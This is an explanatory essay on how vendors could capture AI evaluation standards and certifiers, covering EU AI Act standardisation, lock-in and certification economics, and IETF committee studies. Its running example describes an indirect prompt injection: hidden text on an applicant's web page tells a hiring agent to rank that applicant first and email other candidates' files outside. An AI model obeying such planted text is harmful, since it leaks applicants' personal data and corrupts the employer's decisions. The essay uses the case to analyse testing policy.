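# How AI safety and evaluation standards become captured by particular vendors

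## How an AI test becomes a requirement, and who can control it

A technical standard is a published document that sets out what a product or process must do, or how to test it. Standards exist for plugs, boilers and baby seats, and committees have been writing them for artificial intelligence since the late 2010s. Most standards are voluntary when published, but they become binding when someone with power over a sale requires them. A legislature may make compliance a condition of entering the market, or a hospital may require a certificate in its purchasing terms.

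From then on, a company that sells AI systems, test software, testing services or certificates (a vendor) gains commercially if the test suits its own product, or if everyone else must buy its tools to take the test. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem in older industries and call it capture and lock-in. It is still partly unclear how far AI testing will develop the same problem, because many of the tests that would carry legal weight do not exist yet.

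### One test, from legal phrase to certificate

Suppose a company sells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser. This agent screens job applicants and opens the personal websites they list. One applicant adds a line of white text on a white background, which human visitors can't see. It instructs any AI system to rank this applicant first and email the other candidates' files to an outside address. The agent reads the line with the rest of the page and may act on it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Now suppose a law requires agents to resist it.

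The law would probably be vague. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to risk, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Recruitment systems generally count as high-risk. The article lists some attacks to guard against, such as data poisoning (tampering with training data) and adversarial examples (inputs built to make a model err), but it does not name hidden web instructions. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Nobody can run a test for "appropriate", so someone has to turn the word into a test procedure. A vendor can gain control at five points in the process that leads to a certificate.

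The *text of the standard* comes first. A committee might write that an agent "shall not" act on instructions in web content that its user did not give. In European standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*), so changing "shall not" to "should not" would make the rule optional. The scope of the clause matters just as much. A vendor whose agent handles web pages well but PDF files badly would want the clause to cover only web pages. A vendor with a patent on one kind of defensive filter would want the clause to require that filter.

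Then the committee needs a *test method*, which sets the attacks, the number of pages, the number of tries and the pass mark. Suppose an agent obeys a planted instruction 2% of the time, and the pass mark allows up to 5%. If the method gives the attacker one try per page, the agent passes easily. If it gives ten tries, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and the same agent fails badly. Neither choice is obviously wrong. More fundamentally, Bisconti and Galisai point out that the same model can give different outputs for the same inputs, so a method also has to define how much variation is acceptable. These decisions involve a lot of judgement, and a vendor can steer them towards its own preferences without attracting much attention. If the method uses a fixed list of attacks and one vendor supplied the list, that vendor will have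 known the attacks for months before the test.

A written test method can't be used until someone builds the *test harness*, the software that feeds the pages to the agent, records what the agent does and scores the result. Whoever writes it must settle questions that the committee left open, such as whether drafting the forbidden email without sending it counts as obeying, or whether a crash counts as a pass. The harness also has to connect to the agent, and one built by an agent company tends to fit that company's agent best. Rivals must write adapters, and a fault in an adapter looks like a fault in the agent. Few laboratories are likely to write an alternative harness. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) notes that not every organisation has the expertise or resources to program such tests. Those that don't are left with ready-made libraries.

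The *tester* runs the harness, and may be a team inside the vendor or an outside laboratory. In either case, somebody chooses which version of the agent to test and with which settings. A vendor that picks and pays its own laboratory has influence over it.

The *certificate* comes last and is often the only part that a buyer sees. Its issuer decides what it covers and for how long, which is hard to settle for software that changes often. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" but exempts changes to a learning system that the provider planned and documented beforehand, so whoever decides which changes are exempt has considerable influence over when a system is reassessed. A certifier without competitors can also charge what it likes or delay applications from companies it does not favour.

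Agarwal and Nene divide AI governance in a similar way, but they treat the law as a separate layer, combine the tester and the certificate into one, and name a primary owner for each layer. Governments own only the laws. Standards organisations own the standards and assessment procedures, academia and industry own the tools, and developers and auditors own certification. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, find that in Europe, too, private associations draft the standards and mostly private bodies audit against them, while the EU institutions approve and supervise. This arrangement is old and often works, but it gives vendors several places to seek influence, and blocking one leaves the others open.

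### How a voluntary standard acquires legal force

Since 1985 the EU has kept technical detail out of much of its product law. Under this "New Approach", according to the European Ombudsman, legislators write only the essential requirements and leave the rest to standards. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023) set out the six steps for producing these standards in an overview of standard setting for the AI Act. The European Commission requests a standard from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. Experts in a joint committee draft it. National standards bodies comment on the draft and later vote on it. CEN and CENELEC publish the result. The Commission then checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A standard produced this way, at the Commission's request, is called a harmonised standard.

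Only the citation has legal effect, as Bisconti and Galisai stress. Once a standard is cited, Article 40 of the Act requires everyone to presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the law's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. This presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the public authorities, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards. If the maker of the screening agent showed that the agent passed the standard test, an inspector who still thought it unsafe would have to prove that it broke the law.

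Even then, the standard is legally voluntary. Pouget and colleagues note that a provider may ignore it and work from its own reading of the legal text. Gornet and Maxwell doubt that this freedom is worth much, since proving compliance any other way costs more and takes longer. They call the use of harmonised standards "quasi obligatory" for companies that want to stay competitive, and cite two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. They read *Fra.bo* (2012), a dispute between an Italian maker of pipe fittings and a German certifier, as showing that a presumption of conformity can make a standard mandatory in practice. In *James Elliott* (2016), the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

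So a vendor that shapes one sentence in a draft may be shaping something close to legislation, though no parliament votes on that sentence. The Commission's review is the check on this. Each cited standard must have an annex that maps its clauses to the legal requirements. The Commission has already declined to rely on ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management, because its goals and definitions did not match the Act, and asked for a new standard. Commission officials also attend the drafting committee's meetings, although they do not draft. A biased pass mark in a technical annex is harder to spot, and how well a reviewer can do so probably depends on whether they can run the test.

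The mechanism has barely started to operate for AI. The first standard written for the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management at companies that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC announced it in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) in July, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated that month, the other standards, including cybersecurity, were still in development. Partly because the standards were late, legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. No cited standard yet specifies how to test an agent against hidden instructions.

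Vendors may also be able to avoid such a test. The same regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added a clause on products covered by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of hardware and software. If a high-risk AI system meets certain conditions of that law, authorities must treat it as also meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. A vendor could then care more about the standards under the Cyber Resilience Act.

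### Who checks, and what they check

Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that a product meets a standard or a legal requirement. In self-assessment, which the AI Act calls internal control, the vendor does the checking. Under Annex VI of the Act, the provider verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and verifies that its development process matches the documentation. In third-party assessment, an outside organisation does the checking. In the EU this is a notified body, usually a private organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose.

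Article 43 of the Act sets out which of the two applies to each system. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including recruitment, providers assess their own systems without a notified body. The invented screening agent would therefore need no outside tester under EU law, and any certificate on its maker's website would be there because customers or insurers wanted one.

Biometric systems, such as face recognition, follow a different rule. A provider that has fully applied the harmonised standards may assess its own system. A provider that has applied only part of them must have the system assessed by a notified body. It may choose which one, unless the system is for the police, immigration authorities or EU institutions, in which case a public authority does the assessment. An easy standard therefore also benefits vendors by making it easier to avoid outside assessment.

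Vendors also pay for third-party assessments of their own systems. For certain systems, the 2026 amendments make the Commission's AI Office responsible for any third-party assessment the Act requires, but notified bodies still carry it out, and the provider still pays them directly.

What the assessor examines also matters. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard that the Commission found unsuitable, is a management-system standard. It covers how an organisation runs its AI work, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and document decisions, and what happens when something goes wrong. An auditor at the screening company would ask whether anyone there had considered hidden instructions and written down a plan, but would not need to test the agent on a page containing them. In principle, the company could hold the certificate even if its agent obeyed half the instructions that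 strangers planted.

Such certificates are already common. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, reported in 2026 that Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all held one, and added that it does not guarantee, for example, that nobody can misuse Anthropic's model Claude. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) does not inspect anyone. Private certifiers do, and in the UK a national body has accredited one of them, BSI, which means that it has formally recognised BSI as competent to issue these certificates. BSI (2026), in a comparison with the AI Act's demands, lists several that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves out, such as the reporting of serious incidents. (BSI sells certification, so it has some interest in customers needing a further standard.)

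The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by the Commission's in-house researchers, attributes the difference to whose risks are addressed. Existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act aims to protect the health, safety and rights of individuals. The brief calls for standards that focus on the product and, for cybersecurity, set security objectives along with ways to verify them through testing. EN 18286 is tailored to the Act, but it too is a standard for managing a company, so the first presumption of conformity under the Act does not depend on any test of how a system behaves.

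### Capture and lock-in

Capture occurs when a company or industry causes a lasting shift in a rule, test or certifier away from the public interest and towards its own. Lock-in occurs when users stay with a product because leaving would take too much money or effort, even though a better one exists. People often confuse the two. Either can occur without the other, though a vendor that gets its own test harness written into a standard may well achieve both.

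Agent companies could persuade the committee to raise the pass mark from 5% to 20%. If the harness is free, any laboratory can run it, and buyers can switch agents in an afternoon, then nobody is locked in. The public still gets a weaker test because the industry wanted one. In a second hypothetical case, a university group writes an excellent harness and gives it away. Laboratories train their staff on it, and regulators store five years of results in its format. When a better harness appears, nobody switches because the old results would no longer be comparable. Users are locked in, although no company lobbied for it. A rule that harnesses must exchange results would help in the second case but not the first.

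Lock-in is easier to establish than capture, because one can at least estimate what switching would cost. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, two Harvard scholars of regulation, proposed a demanding test for capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a book they edited. Anyone alleging capture must first state what the public interest is, in a form that others can dispute. They must then show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

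Showing this for the raised pass mark would take a lot of work. A critic would have to defend 5% as the right figure, perhaps as the best rate that agents can reach at a tolerable cost. Comparing drafts would reveal the shift. The accusation might fail on the last condition, since the change could have an innocent cause. On a test of a hundred pages, an agent whose true rate is 5% will usually score between 1% and 9% by chance, and a committee might relax the limit to avoid failing sound products at random, although adding pages would be a better fix. Telling the two explanations apart requires the proposals, emails and minutes.

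Those are hard to get in Europe. Pouget and colleagues report that confidentiality rules forbid the committee's experts from revealing ongoing discussions or working drafts. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman urged the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Until it is, the lack of proven capture in AI standards is weak evidence that no capture has occurred.

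Another objection is that the test is too strict. In a chapter of the same book, James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which regulators come to see the world as the industry does because they share backgrounds and social circles with people in it. This can happen without anyone planning it, so intent may be impossible to show even when the public loses. The strict test is still useful because it guards against concluding that industry has captured a committee just because industry people fill it.

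Companies supply many of the people who write standards. Industry is the largest group of stakeholders at ISO, according to research that Gornet and Maxwell cite. They note that this gives the committees expertise they need, but also gives companies a chance to steer the standards. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts who draft European standards, so employers usually cover their salaries and travel, although a code of conduct binds the experts to work for the benefit of Europe as a whole. Committees probably depend on companies even more than usual when the subject is hidden instructions, because the people who have seen the most attacks work at companies that run agents for millions of users. Without them, a committee might well test for tricks that stopped working a year ago.

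A head count therefore cannot show whether a committee has been captured, since a captured committee and a merely well-informed one could have the same members. Stronger evidence would be a draft that moved towards one vendor's product after that vendor's proposal, against the advice of experts with nothing to sell and without a sound technical reason.

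## What economic models predict about lock-in and captured certifiers

Proving that a company has captured a test requires emails and meeting minutes that outsiders rarely see, but economic theory can show who would profit from capture or lock-in, and when the profit is large enough to be worth pursuing. Four models are useful for AI testing, covering the software that runs a test, the cost of taking it, the choice of certifier and the certifier's honesty. Economists developed all four for other markets, and the worked numbers below are illustrative.

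### Why users can stay with a worse harness

A product has a network effect if each user gains when others use it too. Telephones are the usual example, and a test harness probably has a network effect as well. If most firms run the same harness, their scores are comparable, laboratories know how to use it, and somebody has usually written the adapter a new customer needs. A switching cost is whatever a user must spend again to change supplier, such as the cost of retraining staff. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro, and separately Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, developed much of the theory in the 1980s. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) surveys it at length.

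Suppose that 100 firms use harness A. Each gets a value of 10 from the software itself and another 0.1 for every firm that uses it, so each gets 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20. Then a better harness, B, appears. It is worth 14 plus 0.1 for every firm that uses it, and switching to it costs 3. If all 100 firms switched, each would get 14 + 10 − 3 = 21, and everyone would be better off. But a firm that switches alone gets 14 + 0.1 − 3 = 11.1, so no firm wants to go first and all of them stay with A.

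How many firms would have to move before the rest followed? Let *n* be the number already using B. A firm that stays with A gets 10 + 0.1 × (100 − *n*), and a firm that switches gets 14 + 0.1 × (*n* + 1) − 3. Switching is better when

11.1 + 0.1*n* > 20 − 0.1*n*, or *n* > 44.5.

With 44 firms on B, the next one still slightly prefers A (15.6 against 15.5). With 45, it prefers B, and each firm that switches makes switching more attractive to the others. Economists call this tipping. B declines if it has fewer than 45 users, and A declines if B has more.

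Most of the lock-in here comes from the network effect. Even if switching were free, B would need 30 users before anyone else wanted to join. Without the network effect, every firm would switch at once, since 14 − 3 is more than 10. Even a new firm with nothing to unlearn would choose A, which would give it 20.1 against 14.1 for B. Users may therefore be locked in even when migrating would take little money or staff time.

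A company that owns A could raise its fee by up to 8.9 before any single firm would do better by leaving, even though all 100 firms would already gain by leaving together.

That power need not cost users anything overall, because vendors may compete for it in advance. In the simplest model that Farrell and Klemperer describe, two vendors sell to a customer over two periods and can't commit to later prices. If supplying a harness costs a vendor 5 per period and switching costs the customer 3, the customer's existing vendor can charge 8 in the second period, because switching to a rival that charges 5 would also cost the customer 8. Both vendors foresee this and cut their first price to 2 to win the customer, a pattern Farrell and Klemperer call "bargains followed by ripoffs". The customer pays 10 in total, the same as it would have paid without switching costs.

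Early discounts may not usually make up for the high prices that customers pay once they are locked in. Vendors may be unable to cut early prices far enough, or may spend the money on marketing instead, and the high later prices lead customers to buy too little. Test software may have a further problem if a committee writes one harness into a standard. The harness's owner then competes for the committee's favour, and the firms that will later pay the high price may never get the early discount.

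Farrell and Klemperer report evidence from markets other than test software that switching costs are often substantial. One study estimated them at about 4% of the value of a loan for customers of Norwegian banks. Another found that US federal agencies buying mainframe computers in the 1970s tended to return to their existing vendor, even after accounting for other reasons the two might suit each other. Network effects can also raise prices. By one estimate, up to 30% of the leading spreadsheet's price in the late 1980s was due to its existing user base.

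### Ways out, and the argument over how often lock-in does harm

The example assumes that each firm decides alone and considers only what it would get today. Farrell and Saloner showed in 1985 that the first firm would switch if the firms instead decided one after another, saw the earlier choices, and trusted later firms to reason correctly. The first firm could then foresee that the rest would follow. Farrell and Klemperer find this argument fairly convincing for two groups and much less so for many. In the example, the first firm would have to give up 8.9 based on a forecast of what 44 others would do.

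A large customer can start a switch more easily. If a government or a big employer demanded B from 45 of its suppliers, they would get only 15.5 each at first, but the other 55 firms would then have a reason to follow. Public purchasing can therefore move a market away from a bad harness or toward one. Standards committees can also arrange a joint move, though members with opposing interests may delay it. Suppose 20 of the 100 firms hold years of results in A's format and face a switching cost of 5. They would have good reason to resist a complete move, because it would leave them with 19 instead of 20.

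Because later users follow earlier ones, the first choices in such a market have too much influence, which Farrell and Klemperer call "excess early power". AI testing is still at an early stage, so habits that form now could last a long time. Having several incompatible systems does not solve this problem. According to one account that Farrell and Klemperer cite, competing systems held back the fax machine, invented in 1843, until the industry agreed on a standard in the late 1970s.

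The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think the worry is overdone. In *Network Externality* (1994), they accept that network effects matter, but call the market failures attributed to them "theoretically fragile and empirically undocumented". If everyone would gain from switching to a better product, somebody can make money by organising the switch. In the example, B's owner could pay the first firm 8.9 to switch, the second 8.7 and so on down to 0.1 for the forty-fifth, after which the rest would switch without payment. This would cost 202.5, or about 2 for each of the 100 firms. If the values recur every year but the switching cost does not, each firm gains 4 a year from the second year on, and the owner can easily get its money back.

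Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the most famous example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that QWERTY won through historical accidents and has survived although better layouts exist, notably Dvorak. They reply that nobody has shown QWERTY to be much worse. The evidence is mixed, and the gap may be only a few per cent. Liebowitz and Margolis also find that software products mostly succeed when reviewers rate them more highly, and that prices don't systematically rise after one product has won.

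Farrell and Klemperer's first reply concerns people learning to type for the first time, who choose QWERTY even though they have nothing to unlearn. If Dvorak is even slightly faster, the network effect, meaning the benefit of using the same layout as everyone else, must outweigh the difference in speed. Suppose that typists spend a fifth of their working time typing and that QWERTY slows them by 5%. The network effect must then be worth at least 1% of their earnings, even though most people work at their own keyboard. The second reply is that QWERTY may have been the best keyboard on sale when it won but still the wrong one to settle on for a century. It competed only against the keyboards available at the time, and the market had no way to make typists wait for a better one.

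In *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, Klemperer (2005) calls the view that network effects are generally not very significant "probably a minority one". But the number of economists who hold a view settles little, and Farrell and Klemperer admit that case studies and statistics do not resolve whether markets with network effects reach efficient outcomes. It is fair to say that a worse harness can survive, but nobody knows how often this happens.

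The Liebowitz and Margolis argument is also weaker for tests than for keyboards. It depends on an owner who can pay users to switch and on users who are free to accept. A harness that a university gives away has no owner with 202.5 to spend on such payments. Klemperer notes that, for this reason, competition between networks favours proprietary technology over open alternatives. If a law or a standard names harness A, users can't switch to B even if its owner offers to pay them.

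If results carry over, so that a score from either harness means the same to everyone, each firm gets the benefit of all 100 users whichever harness it runs. A lone switcher then gets 14 + 10 − 3 = 21, against 20 for staying. Each firm gains by switching whatever the others do, so there is no tipping point. A's owner could have raised its fee by 8.9 when results didn't carry over, but now has to cut it by 1 to keep its customers. It therefore has a strong motive to prevent results from carrying over, for instance with a private file format or a patent. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms probably choose incompatibility too often, and they cautiously favour policies that encourage compatibility.

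### Raising rivals' costs

A vendor can gain from a costly test even if it doesn't own any of the testing tools. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models a market with one large firm and a fringe of small rivals that take the market price as given. If something such as a new mandatory test raises everyone's costs, but raises the small firms' costs more, they produce less or leave, and the market price rises. The large firm comes out ahead if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. It doesn't need to bankrupt anyone or sell at a loss for years, as a firm does when it tries to ruin its competitors with low prices.

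Suppose the test for hidden web instructions costs 2 million a year for each product, regardless of sales. That is 0.2% of sales for a company that sells 1 billion a year, and 20% for one that sells 10 million. If the smaller company used to keep 15% of its sales as profit, it would now lose half a million a year.

A fixed cost like this one helps a large firm mainly by driving smaller ones out. A small firm that stays has no immediate reason to raise its prices, because the cost of serving one more customer hasn't changed. But suppose ten small companies give up, and the large one picks up half of their combined 100 million in sales. If it earns 20% on these extra sales, it gains 10 million after spending 2 million on the test. The test also discourages newcomers, but this is harder to observe because there is no count of companies that were never founded.

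Frequent retesting makes the difference larger. If every major update needs a new test and both companies update five times a year, each pays 10 million a year. This is 1% of the large company's sales and all of the small company's. The AI Act's rule on which changes count as a "substantial modification" could therefore matter as much to small vendors as the pass mark does.

The prediction fails if the cost grows with the firm's size. With a fee of 0.2% of sales, the small company would pay 20,000, and the large one would gain no advantage. The prediction also fails if small firms can share the expense, perhaps by building on a component that has already passed, or if new firms can enter cheaply despite the test. A large company gains less if it has several rivals of similar size, because they all compete for the customers the small firms leave behind.

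Even where its conditions hold, the model isn't evidence that anyone acted on the incentive. A good test of an AI agent takes skilled people and computing time, and some of that cost is the same for every product. A large company may back such a test because it wants safer agents and still benefit from the cost to its rivals. Its reaction to a cheaper but equally strict test, such as a free harness that small firms could run themselves, would reveal more about its motives. If it opposed that test without a technical reason, suspicion would be justified.

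Certification may benefit the public despite the loss of some sellers, because it helps buyers find good products. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim model markets in which buyers can't judge quality for themselves. They find that certification can lower overall welfare if it is expensive or inaccurate, even though it improves the allocation of goods. Most of that loss comes from how certification changes the market rather than from the direct cost of certifying.

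### Choosing a certifier that buyers will still believe

Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, predict that when vendors can pick their own certifier, those with weaker products tend to choose stricter certifiers, which is nearly the opposite of what one might expect. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, restate the model compactly.

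In this model, a product's value to its users is the sum of three parts, *a* + *b* + *c*. Everyone can see *a*, the product's known strength. Neither the seller nor the users know *b*, its hidden quality, which a certifier can discover. The seller chooses *c*, the concessions it makes to users, such as free patent licences or a lower price. Concessions reduce the seller's profit.

Certifiers differ in how much they care about the seller. Each endorses a product if the users' benefit plus some weight times the seller's profit is at least zero. A certifier with a weight of 0 considers only the users' benefit, while one with a weight of 1 values the seller's profit just as highly, so it will endorse some products that are bad for users. Users know each certifier's weight but not what it found about the product, and they adopt an endorsed product only if they expect to benefit on average.

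First, the seller chooses a certifier and a concession. The certifier then examines the product and either endorses it or refuses, and finally users decide whether to adopt it. A friendlier certifier is more likely to endorse the product, but its endorsement is less convincing to users.

In an invented example, the hidden quality is equally likely to lie anywhere from −20 to 20. The seller's profit is 21 − *c*²/8, so small concessions reduce it only slightly and large ones reduce it much more. The agent has a poor reputation, with a known strength of −15.

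| Certifier's weight on the seller's profit | Concession | Chance of endorsement | Users adopt after endorsement? | Seller's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 27.5% | Yes | 4.5 |
| 2/3 | 6 | 55% | Yes, just | 9.1 |
| 1 | 6 | 69% | No | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 65% | Yes, just | 8.5 |

The strictest certifier rejects the agent too often. A certifier with a weight of 1 approves the agent more than two-thirds of the time, but users know that this certifier approves too much and ignore it. The seller can win users back by raising its concession to 8, but it does better with a somewhat stricter certifier and a concession of 6. No other combination gives the seller more than 9.1.

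A well-regarded agent with a known strength of −5 does best by choosing the certifier with a weight of 1 and making a concession of only 4. It wins endorsement 95% of the time and expects a profit of 18. Users already think fairly well of this agent, so even a lenient certifier's endorsement persuades them. In general, a seller picks the friendliest certifier that its users will still believe, and a seller with a weaker product needs a stricter certifier and has to concede more.

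A friendly certifier's approval of a good product therefore doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong. Lerner and Tirole go further, concluding that regulation can't improve on private choices when a standard is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation of attractive standards makes society worse off. *Certifying New Technologies*, however, presents a related model in which a standards body can certify a technology effectively only if it gives enough weight to users' interests.

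All this assumes that sellers have many certifiers to choose from. If there are only a few, the certifiers gain bargaining power and the pattern weakens. Chiao and colleagues show that a seller-friendly body may then demand large concessions and attract weak products, while a user-friendly one asks for few to attract strong products. Statistical studies of standards bodies have tested these predictions.

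Sellers can also apply to more than one certifier. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole find conditions under which a seller applies first to a demanding certifier that doesn't disclose rejections, then to a less demanding one if rejected. A buyer who sees only the final certificate can't tell whether a stricter certifier rejected the product. An employer shopping for a screening agent would want to know about every application for certification, including the failed ones.

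The assumption most likely to fail in AI testing is that users know how friendly each certifier is and can refuse to believe it. Suppose a law requires a certificate and treats all approved certifiers' certificates as equal, and buyers need a certified agent but can't tell the certifiers apart. The seller with the poor reputation could then go to a certifier with a weight of 2, which would approve the agent without any concession, however bad its hidden quality. The seller's profit would rise from an expected 9.1 to a certain 21. Compulsory certification can therefore remove the check that buyers' scepticism placed on the choice of certifier, unless the authority that approves certifiers is sceptical in the buyers' place.

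### When a certifier stays honest

In the forum-shopping model, certifiers have sympathies but don't take bribes. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, asks what stops certifiers from taking bribes. Strausz uses "capture" more narrowly than Carpenter and Moss do, to mean that a certifier takes payment for a false certificate. In one of the real cases behind Strausz's model, a German laboratory had carried out some 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE, or mad cow disease, and in 2002 the German government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle. The main motive was apparently to save money on testing, and producers knew how sloppy the work was.

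Suppose a new product comes to market in each period. Its value to buyers is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only its seller knows it. Without a certifier, buyers pay 50, the average. A single certifier, whose tests cost it nothing, then offers to measure the value exactly for a fee of 25. Sellers whose products are worth more than 50 pay the fee. The others sell without a certificate, and buyers pay them 25, the average value of the remaining products. The certifier has a customer in half of the periods, so it earns 12.5 per period on average.

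The seller of a worthless product would get 25 without a certificate and 100 with a false certificate for a value of 100, so it is willing to pay a bribe of up to 75. If the certifier accepts, the buyer finds out as soon as it uses the product, and no buyer ever trusts the certifier again.

Whether the certifier accepts depends on how much it values the future. If money in the next period is worth 90% as much to it as money today, its future honest profits are worth 12.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 12.5 × 9 = 112.5. That is more than 75, so it refuses. In general, the certifier stays honest as long as

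value of the bribe to the certifier ≤ value today of all its future honest profits.

If two certifiers split the same business evenly, each has only 56.25 in future profits to lose. The bribe is still 75, so both would take it. No other fee would keep them honest, because even the fee that helps most leaves each with too little future profit. A low fee can also lead a single certifier to take a bribe. If it charged 10, it would serve 80% of sellers and earn 8 per period, so its future profits would be worth 72, less than the 90 it could get as a bribe for a false certificate.

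In Strausz's model, competition ends with one honest certifier charging a lower fee than a monopolist would have chosen, although many people read the result as an argument that competition corrupts certifiers. Buyers observe the fees and can work out which ones are compatible with honesty, so they ignore any certifier that charges less than about 13 in the example. Price competition pushes the fee down to that level, where only a certifier with the whole market earns enough to stay honest. The danger is that several certifiers continue to share the market, or that buyers accept cheap certificates because they don't know how high the fee must be to keep a certifier honest.

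The same reasoning explains why outside certifiers exist. If ten sellers take turns and each vouches for its own products, a seller that lies today loses only sales that are ten periods apart. Those sales are worth about 27 to it now, while the lie can bring in 100. A certifier that serves all ten sellers puts all their reputations at risk whenever it accepts one bribe.

Making bribes harder to pay also helps. If the certifier can accept only indirect favours, which are worth half as much to it as cash, the bribe of 75 is worth 37.5, and even the two competing certifiers stay honest. Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved the false accounts of the energy company Enron, allegedly received lucrative additional contracts as its reward. In response, the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 separated auditing from consulting. Strausz warns that this could backfire, because an auditor with less future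 income from a client has less to lose by being dishonest. But consulting work can be a bribe as well as a reward for honesty, and which effect is larger depends on the contracts.

The model's results all depend on buyers detecting every false certificate and never forgiving one. If buyers detect false certificates only some of the time, the single certifier's expected loss from issuing one is 112.5 multiplied by the chance of detection, so it stays honest only if that chance is at least two-thirds. That rate may be realistic for laboratories that test toasters. But an employer whose screening agent sent candidates' files to a stranger might never notice, or might not trace the leak to a sentence hidden in one applicant's website. Even if it traced the leak, one failure wouldn't prove the certificate false, because an agent that obeys 2% of planted instructions would have passed an honest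 test with a 5% limit.

Buyers must also be able to leave, because a certifier with the whole market has the strongest reason to stay honest only if it can lose that market. If the law requires its certificate and no other body may issue one, customers have to return even after a scandal, and that reason disappears. A government that wants the benefits of a single certifier would have to be willing to replace it, and would need another body that could take over.

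### What strict certifiers do to the number of vendors

Bizzotto and Harstad's *The Choice of Certifier in Endogenous Markets* shows why the public is not always better off with a strict certifier than with one run by the industry. In their model, firms decide whether to enter a market and how much to invest in quality before the certifier sets its threshold, based on what they expect the certifier to do.

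A certifier that cares about quality and harm to outsiders, as a campaigning organisation might, sets a demanding threshold. This keeps profits small, so few firms enter, but those that do invest heavily. An industry association cares mostly about its members' profits, so it sets an easier threshold, and more firms enter but invest less. Which certifier is better for society depends on how much investment, entry and effects on outsiders matter in that market.

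*Certification of Corporate Social Responsibility Activities in Oligopolistic Markets* reaches a similar ranking for a different kind of certificate. For-profit certifiers set the lowest standard and non-governmental organisations the highest, while a public certifier that maximises welfare falls in between, so the strictest standard can be too strict, as in the previous model. Industry output is highest under for-profit certifiers and lowest under non-governmental organisations.

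Effects on outsiders probably matter most for the screening agent. If it obeys a hidden instruction and leaks files, those files belong to job applicants, who neither chose the agent nor paid for it. Employers may care less about this than applicants do, and an industry association would have little reason to correct them, which favours a demanding certifier. But if only two or three companies could afford to meet that certifier's threshold, employers would have few agents to choose from, and each of those companies would have more influence over the next version of the test.

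## What studies of standards committees show

Economists have used the records of technical standards committees to study how companies behave when a standard is worth money. Some of the best records come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards the Internet runs on and does much of its work on public mailing lists. Most of its early members were academic or government researchers. By 1993 about half of the participants came from companies, and by 2001 more than 80% did.

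### Commercial interest and delay

Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, used this change to find out whether commercial interest slows a committee down. The paper measures commercial interest as the share of organisations on each IETF working group's mailing list that had .com or .net addresses in the year before a draft first appeared. It calls this share the "suit-to-beard ratio", where suits are company people and beards are academics. The average was 73%.

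Companies may crowd into difficult subjects that take longer anyway, so comparing more and less commercial groups would be misleading. The IETF offers a good comparison because its groups publish both standards, which tell developers exactly what to do, and documents that only give information or describe an experiment. Both kinds go through the same review, often in the same group, so a slow chair or a hard subject should delay both. Companies have much less reason to fight over a document that nobody has to follow. If commercial interest delays only the standards, the likely cause is companies fighting over the outcome.

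Simcoe found that standards took longer as company participation rose between 1993 and 2003. In the main estimate, based on 773 standards and 393 other documents, each extra percentage point of company participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with the other documents. Participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which adds up to about 234 days (30 × 7.8), or almost eight months. The average standard took 774 days.

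The eight-month estimate depends partly on the comparison group. For each extra point, standards took about 4.5 days longer and the other documents took about 3.3 days less, a difference of 7.8 days. Looking at standards alone, Simcoe found an increase of 4.2 days per point, or about four months in total. Comparing documents within the same working group gave 5.4 days per point.

Another version corrected for authors who give up on a controversial standard and publish it as a non-binding document. IETF authors write "MUST" or "SHALL" in capitals to mark a requirement, so the number of such words in the first draft suggests what they originally intended. This correction raised the estimate to 12.3 days a point, or about a year in total, though with a wide margin of error. The exact figure is uncertain, but the direction is the same in every version.

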